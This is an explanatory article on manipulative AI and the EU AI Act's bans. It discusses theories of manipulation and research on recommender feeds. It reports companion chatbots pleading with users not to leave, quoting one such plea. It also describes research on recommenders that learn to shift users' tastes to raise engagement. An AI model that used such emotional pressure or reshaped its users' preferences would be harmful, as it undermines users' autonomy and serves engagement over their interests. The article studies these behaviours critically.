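# Manipulative AI systems and their prohibition under AI regulation

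## Influence by AI systems and the European ban in outline

Manipulative AI systems influence people by bypassing or undermining their ability to decide for themselves. The influence can come through a feed, a chat window, an advertisement or a synthetic voice. It may serve a company's revenue or a fraudster's scheme, or be unintended. Philosophers and lawyers dispute where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Article 5 of the European Union's general law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), has nonetheless banned the most harmful forms since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

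Companion chatbots, apps such as Replika and Character.ai that offer an artificial friend or partner, make a good test case. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six of them. The language model GPT-4o simulated users, exchanging four rounds of messages with each companion before the researchers sent a goodbye. They collected 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Participants who said goodbye to a chatbot and read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for another 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for those who got a polite farewell.

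That reply is plainly a pressure tactic, and on average it worked. Whether it is unlawful in the EU also depends on who supplied the app and where, whether the pressure changed a decision, and most of all how much harm followed.

AI systems influence people in broadly three ways. Attention steering affects what people notice, by selecting what to show them, in what order, and what to leave out. Suggestion affects what they believe or want, through cues they do not perceive or through what the system tells them. Inducement gets them to act, spend, disclose something or keep using a service, through rewards, pressure or emotional appeals such as an AI companion's plea.

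The AI Act refers instead to "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques and to the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which correspond only loosely to these three terms. Suggestion through imperceptible cues comes closest to the subliminal techniques, and suggestion through falsehoods to the deceptive ones. Attention steering and inducement will usually have to qualify as manipulative techniques, or as exploitation of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

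### The systems behind the influence

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts, products or songs to show a person when there are too many to look through. It typically first narrows the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, often by collaborative filtering, which selects items that people with a similar history liked. It then predicts how the user would react to each candidate and combines the predictions into a score, using weights that the company sets. If a company gives one point for a click and five for watching to the end, a video with a 30% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a full viewing scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. It will rank above a video with a 50% chance of a click that almost nobody finishes. The weights therefore determine which items the system favours, and these need not be the ones that are good for the user. De Freitas and colleagues, drawing on earlier marketing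 research, point out that collaborative filtering may reinforce people's existing tastes and discourage them from exploring.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Companion apps run on such models, according to *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced by the European consumer organisation BEUC with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris. BEUC distinguishes companions from ordinary chatbots by their memory of the user, mirroring of the user's emotions, humanlike design and constant availability.

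A model trained only to predict text continues the text it is given, so developers train it further to give replies that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to give each reply a score r. It sets the scores so that people are more likely to prefer reply A to reply B when the gap r(A) − r(B) is larger. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

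Instead of using hired raters, a company can train on thumbs-up clicks, session length or whether the user came back the next day. The training will then favour whatever keeps people using the product. One by-product of training on people's preferences is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their beliefs.

The plea may come from the character's instructions, if the company wrote clinginess into them. But a model can learn to give needy replies without anyone asking for them, if such replies lengthen conversations and the training rewards long conversations. It may also have picked up the manner from romantic fiction in its training text. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, which the researchers take as a sign of default behaviour. Flourish used none of them, which suggests that a companion app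 can do without them.

### Four tiers of risk

The AI Act regulates AI according to the risk it poses. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025; "the Guidelines") distinguish four tiers of risk. Article 5 bans practices in the top tier, unacceptable risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine banned practices, including manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. The next tier, high risk, covers systems that the law permits but subjects to requirements, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers.

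The third tier is transparency risk, which the Commission also calls limited risk. For chatbots, this mainly means that the provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. All other systems carry minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves them to voluntary codes of conduct.

The tiers overlap more than the Commission's picture of a pyramid suggests. A companion chatbot can fall under the disclosure duty and also breach Article 5 if it manipulates someone harmfully. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked, these are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The large language model underneath a companion app will normally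 be one. Article 5, however, applies to AI systems, which here means the app. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recommenders and chatbots both clearly fit that definition.

### Who has to do what for the ban to apply

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) attach to three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it.

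"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. The European Commission counts every channel of supply, including downloads, cloud access, physical products containing the system, and programming interfaces. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, for the purpose the provider intended, either directly to the organisation that will run it or for the supplier's own use. A public authority that builds a tool in-house and starts running it has put it into service. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it broadly to cover any deployment during the system's life, its integration into a larger service, and even misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

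Responsibility falls mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds and operates a companion app is both. Someone who chats with the companion at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Where provider and deployer are different firms, the Commission wants responsibility assigned according to each firm's control, taking into account which is best placed to prevent the harm. An American firm that offers its app in a single Member State has placed it on the EU market, and the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it.

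The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. The Commission notes that developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that would look manipulative in a consumer product. The Act does, however, cover tests in real-world conditions, and Article 5 also applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

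### The text of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice when all of the following conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort materially the behaviour of a person or a group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
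4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This happens in a manner that causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons, or is reasonably likely to do so.

Article 5(1)(b) has a shorter list:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or a specific group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
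3. The objective or the effect is to distort materially the behaviour of that person, or of someone who belongs to that group.
4. This happens in a manner that causes that person or another person significant harm, or is reasonably likely to do so.

The second ban makes no mention of an informed decision, or of a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

The numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble, called recitals, explain the lawmakers' purpose and help readers interpret the articles. *Recital 29*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or subvert their autonomy and free choice. It adds that the bans do not require a provider or deployer to have intended significant harm, as long as such harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such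 as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The bans also exclude lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy.

A firm that offers the companion app in the EU satisfies the first condition of Article 5(1)(a). Whether the companion's openly sentimental plea is a manipulative technique is arguable. The user can see it, but the recital also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. The experiment is fair evidence that the plea changes behaviour on average, but the difference was 26 seconds, which is not significant harm. A dependent user who gets the same plea every night for a year is a harder case, because the recital also covers harm that accumulates over time.

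BEUC doubts that Article 5 will do much about companion chatbots. It finds the definitions of the banned practices too uncertain and argues that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological damage. The second point goes too far as a reading of the text, because the recital expressly names adverse effects on psychological health. It is more persuasive as a prediction of what a regulator can prove.

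### Who has the last word, and what changed in 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first prohibitions began to apply six months later. The Commission published the Guidelines, which the Act instructed it to write, on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are meant to help national authorities and companies but are not binding on either. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, so a firm could follow the Commission's reading and still lose in court. The Guidelines' many examples are only indicative, because each case needs its own assessment. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, makes the same point and adds that the Guidelines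 have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025.

The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only adds to Article 5 and leaves the wording of points (a) and (b) unchanged. The new points, (ba) and (bb), cover AI systems that generate or "manipulate" intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. "Manipulate" here means altering an image, not influencing a person. The European Commission counts the two points together as the ninth banned practice, effective from December 2026.

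Under the new points, the provider of a system that was not intended to produce such material breaches the ban only if the outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has failed to put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The older bans, including the one on manipulation, have no comparable rule. The nearest equivalent for manipulation is in Recital 29, under which it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from external factors beyond the provider's or deployer's control. Article 5 does not specify which precautions would be enough for a provider whose chatbot starts pleading with its users.

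## Manipulation and how it differs from persuasion, coercion and deception

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. For example, a companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave offers no argument for staying, but the user can still close the app. Someone who persuades rationally gives reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh. Someone who coerces leaves the other person only one acceptable option, as a robber with a gun does. The robber's victim is still thinking clearly, since handing over the wallet is the sensible thing to do. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish manipulation from coercion on the grounds that manipulation compromises a person's capacity to decide, while coercion leaves it intact.

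Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues class it as one kind of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real, recent crashes.

### The main philosophical accounts

Many kinds of influence, such as dressing up for a job interview, are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet seem innocent. A definition of manipulation has to explain how it differs from these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most proposed definitions into three groups.

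One group of theories defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, although Noggle thinks such methods work far less well than people imagine. Guilt trips are a counterexample, because the target may deliberate for days and most people would still call the guilt trip manipulative. Philosophers can broaden the definition to cover any non-rational influence, but it would then include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and wearing a smart suit to an interview.

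On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters for the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. But the account does not seem to cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the teenager tricks nobody and the parent who gives in may have no false beliefs. Supporters also disagree about who decides that a state is faulty. If the manipulator has to regard it as faulty, a machine with no opinions could never trick anyone.

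Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. However, this view doesn't cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Most supporters of the view therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

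Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but does not explain what the two have in common. Noggle has more recently argued that both induce mistakes, since people who yield to pressure act against their own better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, which a case can have to different degrees.

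Much of the debate about technology starts from a fourth idea, hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a further condition from their work, that the target could not easily become aware of the influence. Computer scientists use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that the system hides from them. The idea of hidden influence suits feeds and targeted advertising, and it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both work openly.

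Some manipulation, however, is plain to its victim. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects several cases:

- A father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels the trip.
- A worker competes for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. She does, and he gets the job.
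- An expert in targeted advertising, about to turn 30, sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that these people knew what was happening and could take it into account. They say that those who could not resist were coerced and that the others acted on bad reasons. This is hard to accept in the daughter's case, because she had an acceptable alternative and her father was still playing on her feelings. Klenk adds that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the view implies that the salesman has not manipulated anyone, even though he would have treated a more gullible buyer the same way.

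The companion's plea counts as manipulation on some accounts but not on others. It does not bypass reason in the strict sense, because the user reads it and can think about it, but it does exert pressure. It is also trickery if it makes the user feel guilty about abandoning somewho is not being hurt, and hidden influence if the user does not realise that the company profits from longer conversations.

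### Incentives and intent in a trained system

Carroll and colleagues are interested in manipulation that no designer planned. They characterise it by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for these incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through whatever those decisions affect, to the reward. If a path from an AI companion's replies to its reward runs through the user's attachment, the system has an incentive to influence that attachment.

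The period over which a system maximises its reward matters too. For example, a calm video might hold a viewer for 5 minutes and leave their habits unchanged, while an enraging one holds them for 4 minutes but makes them stay for 8 next time instead of 5. A recommender that maximises viewing time in the current session will choose the calm video, but one that maximises total time across both sessions will choose the enraging one, because it yields 12 minutes (4 + 8) rather than 10 (5 + 5).

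Incentives alone are not enough to identify manipulation. A system with an incentive to manipulate may have had too little data or training to learn how. A model can also pick up manipulation from its training text without any such incentive.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. They attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not mean that the system has a mind or moral status, and they hold designers responsible either way. A stricter definition, which they take from Hal Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it.

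An AI companion trained on session length could satisfy most of Ashton's conditions. It could have said a polite goodbye instead, the logs record how long the user stayed, and longer sessions earn more reward. Foresight is harder to establish because whatever a language model represents about the world is implicit in its parameters, and researchers cannot simply read it directly from them.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a test that relies less on inspecting a system's internals. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A developer could retrain the companion in a setting where pleading makes users leave sooner. If it stopped pleading and started holding users some other way, it would seem to be pursuing influence. If the pleas persisted, they would look more like a habit copied from fiction. This tests the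 training process as well as the model, since the finished model may plead without any calculation, because training favoured replies that kept users from leaving.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. If a definition leaves intent out, a system that tries out replies at random could count as manipulative because it produced a covert and harmful one by accident. But people do not always manipulate on purpose either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, without consciously meaning to.

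Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than by an intention to mislead. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do something and does not care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons they have for doing it. He uses the word neutrally, so parents who distract a toddler can be manipulating permissibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related option for algorithms, based on whether the designer took enough care to keep the system from manipulating. That seems the most practical approach for a regulator, who can examine what a company optimised for and which checks it ran. The AI Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" is a legal term and need not match any of these definitions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interprets the phrase through incentives, intent and covertness, and takes intent to require a systematic pattern rather than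 humanlike reasoning.

### Covertness, and harm to the decision or from it

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and they think manipulation probably requires it. If people know about an influence, it is persuasion when they meaningfully assent to it and coercion when they do not.

It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert: that a system is operating, how it selects what to show, or how its developers trained it. Hardly anyone understands the recommenders they use, so if not knowing how a system was trained were enough, nearly every feed would be covert. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is unreliable because the question can prompt them to say yes.

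Judging whether a system harms people requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a social media feed, the alternative could be random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each gives a different answer. Comparing people with how they were before does not solve the problem, because a good news service also changes their beliefs. If all deliberate influence counted as manipulation, software that arranges mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulative.

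Some manipulation benefits its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but finding another way would still have been better.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm is damage that results from the belief or action the person is led to. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when sound nutrition advice persuades someone to serve a child a healthy meal that contains an allergen. Manipulation causes process harm whether or not outcome harm follows. A single conversation can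 include both persuasion and manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about their body.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation so that every case involves process harm, whatever the outcome. Cohen, by contrast, counts small acts that ease social awkwardness as manipulation and sees nothing typically bad in them. Under the AI Act, both technique and outcome matter, although Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Undermining someone's judgement does not breach Article 5(1)(a) unless worse harm is likely to follow. Researchers therefore try to measure process harm and outcome harm separately.

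### The Commission's line between manipulation and persuasion

Article 5(1)(a) does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission's Guidelines give four considerations for recognising lawful persuasion, and allow it to appeal to emotion as well as reason.

The Commission first uses transparency to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A persuasive system explains its aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. The Commission contrasts personalised recommendations from a transparent algorithm that users can control with imperceptible images that push them towards a choice. It then considers whose interests the influence serves, since manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent also matters "in certain cases", where people know about the attempt to influence them and freely choose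 it.

Complying with other laws, such as data protection law, also makes a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion but does not guarantee it. This standard may change, because the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices.

One of the Commission's examples is an advertising system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. This is an easy case because the system is not transparent, works against shoppers' interests and lacks their consent. By contrast, the Commission accepts a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better.

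In a harder case between these two, the shop announces that it will read customers' moods and time its expensive offers accordingly. It is then transparent but still working against its customers, and the Commission does not say which matters more. The better answer is that the shop is still manipulating them, because a notice read at sign-up does little for them months later, when the offer arrives at a weak moment. Whether the ban applies still depends on the harm.

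The other example is an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission says it is not manipulative if it operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. The result is sensible, but the reasoning does not fit well with Article 5(1)(a), which lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, because a cue remains imperceptible even when users consent to it. A better reason to allow the app is that it does not distort users' decisions, since they have already decided to learn the language and the cues help them do it. If the same app used hidden cues to sell a premium subscription, users' agreement to the lessons would not cover those cues.

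### Whether disclosure or consent is enough

The argument that influence is acceptable when people know about it or ask for it rests on respect for their choices. Someone who knows about an influence can argue with it, discount it or leave. People also ask for influence they could not easily exert on themselves, such as a recommender that gets them to study more mathematics. Audiences at plays and magic shows happily let performers play on their emotions and misdirect their attention. Calling all of this manipulation in the bad sense would override the judgement of the people the rule is supposed to protect.

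But knowing about an influence does not always weaken it, as with the advertising expert who understood the baby advertisements perfectly. The companion's plea was also in full view, yet in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues it kept people in the conversation longer on average. Klenk also worries that if exposing manipulation were enough to end it, victims would seem partly at fault for not noticing, and governments might choose to educate the public instead of regulating the firms.

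People can also be manipulated into consenting. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, so a company cannot justify a manipulative practice with consent it obtained by nagging or misleading people. The Commission is stricter about medical treatment than about language lessons, and interprets the exception for treatment as covering subliminal techniques only with the explicit consent of the patient or their legal representative.

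The objections defeat the general claim, especially for disclosure alone, but they do not show that consent never works. Consent is most convincing when it covers the particular technique and purpose, and when the person was not manipulated into giving it and can withdraw it while the influence is operating. The language app can meet those conditions. A companion that pleads whenever the user tries to leave has more trouble meeting the last one, because the user would withdraw consent by leaving.

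## Attention steering: influencing what people notice

A feed can influence people using only true statements. Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and a resident's feed has 200 posts about it, of which she will read 20. The feed might select mostly posts about cost overruns in other cities and put the angriest first, where she is most likely to see it. It might show her the city's reply only after the vote, and leave out an independent report on journey times. Every post could be accurate, and she might still vote differently than she would have after reading another 20. She can check or dispute the claims she reads, but not those in the 180 posts she never sees.

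A system can steer attention without anyone intending it. Many feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, so what people see or miss depends on those predictions.

### From predicted engagement to the screen

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For you" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. X describes the main components, and BestHub's *How X's Open‑Source "For You" Recommendation Engine Works* gives the order in which they run:

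1. The system collects candidate posts from accounts that the user follows and from a global pool of other posts.
2. It removes duplicates, expired posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A neural network estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it or replying to it.
4. The system combines these probabilities into a weighted score and marks down repeated posts by the same author.
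5. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and makes a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

A post ranked 300th in a feed is still on the platform, but hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system that ranks its feed, so a neural network learns from users' behaviour which posts are relevant. If angry posts attract replies and replies carry enough weight in the ranking, the feed will favour angry posts even if no engineer writes a rule to do so.

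This kind of ranking treats engagement as a sign that the user wanted the post. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed", and those that people report "stated". *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the two differ among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

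The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the latest ones, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

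Ranking by stated preferences has its own problem. When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side. Users saw about as much hostility towards their opponents as before.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that users would see in X's algorithmic feed in 2023 with the first 100 in its chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%) and political activists (27%, compared with 22%). People who follow several newspapers may not realise how much of the news the default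 feed leaves out.

### How a system can learn to change its users

So far, the system takes the user's tastes as given and looks for posts that fit them. But what the feed shows can change those tastes, as when the enraging video made viewers stay longer the next time. In an invented example, a feed can show a user two kinds of item. The user clicks on item A with a probability of 0.5 every time. The probability for item B starts at 0.3, but each showing makes the user like it more and raises the probability by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9.

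| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click if always showing A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a click if always showing B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected clicks so far, A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Expected clicks so far, B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

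A short-sighted system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A. A system that maximises clicks over all ten rounds shows B, which does worse in the first two rounds but cultivates the taste. Both strategies have the same total clicks after five rounds, so any longer horizon favours B.

Let xₜ be the item shown in round t, uₜ the user's state (here, the chance of clicking on B), and r(xₜ, uₜ) the expected reward. The next state, uₜ₊₁, depends on both uₜ and xₜ. A short-sighted system picks the xₜ that maximises r(xₜ, uₜ). A far-sighted one maximises the total over ten rounds, r(x₁, u₁) + … + r(x₁₀, u₁₀). Since x₁ affects u₂ and every later state, the far-sighted system gains reward by choosing items partly for how they change the user's state.

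Whether that is bad depends on what B is. B could be opera, and a good music teacher also accepts a few dull lessons at the start. But the sum of clicks would be the same if B were gambling videos.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the wider phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the data it later receives. They pointed out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by becoming a better predictor or by making its users more predictable. Short-sighted training normally prevents the system from learning the second method, because the benefit arrives too late to affect training.

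Their experiments show that developers can undo this protection by accident. In one test, an action earned a learner half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on immediate reward took the half point, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added a method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often gave up the half point, although each was still training on immediate reward alone. Those that happened to give it up tended to score better later, so the method copied them.

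The researchers also tried the method in a simulated news service. The recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top, so it doesn't measure how strongly real readers react.

Companies run a similar selection process when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that brings back the most users, a practice Milli and colleagues describe. Even if each version optimizes only for short-term results, this process favors versions that have lasting effects on users.

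Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that the feed makes easy to satisfy. A far-sighted recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the far-sighted system fell to −0.08 and the short-sighted one to 1.99. The same calculation for the invented user gives 3.0 clicks for ten showings of B and 5.0 for ten of A.

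Since tastes also change without any recommender, Carroll and colleagues added a second standard, the tastes that users would have developed if the system had shown them random items. They call changes close to either standard "safe shifts" and propose that companies investigate any recommender that departs far from them. When they penalised such departures during training, the far-sighted system's score, judged by users' initial tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

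These results show that the incentive exists and that a system can learn to follow it, but not how often this happens, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward changing users. The researchers also say that nobody has measured the extent of the problem in practice.

Short-sighted systems are not entirely safe either. In the simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. In the invented example, three experimental showings of B would raise its chance of a click to 0.6, and the short-sighted system would then choose it too. From outside, this would look just like a system discovering a taste that the user already had. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the draft law, likewise notes that it is hard to tell whether real recommenders are learning people's preferences or nudging them.

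### Experiments on real feeds

The first large experiments that changed real social media feeds found no detectable effect on users' political polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four on Facebook and Instagram. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and the others reduced reshared posts, moved down posts from like-minded sources, and removed political advertising.

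Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off an algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed made no significant difference to any of these views.

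The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. After the experiment, participants who had been on the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts in that feed than those who had not.

This is good evidence that a ranking can keep affecting people after it is switched off. It is weaker evidence about the difference between switching on and switching off, because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from others. It also does not show that X's system had learned to cultivate conservative tastes, since the algorithm may simply have promoted posts that attracted engagement that day. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective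 polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

A more targeted change did affect this gap. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. For ten days, they showed 1,256 participants either more or fewer of these posts. People who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Stray and colleagues put the effect at about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

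Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 desktop users over six months around the 2024 American presidential election. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage, while another added posts from 95 credible news sources. Across all five, the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by an average of 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years.

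That comparison makes the result sound larger than it is. The effect on the main index of polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations, and only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. However, their phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably weakened the effect.

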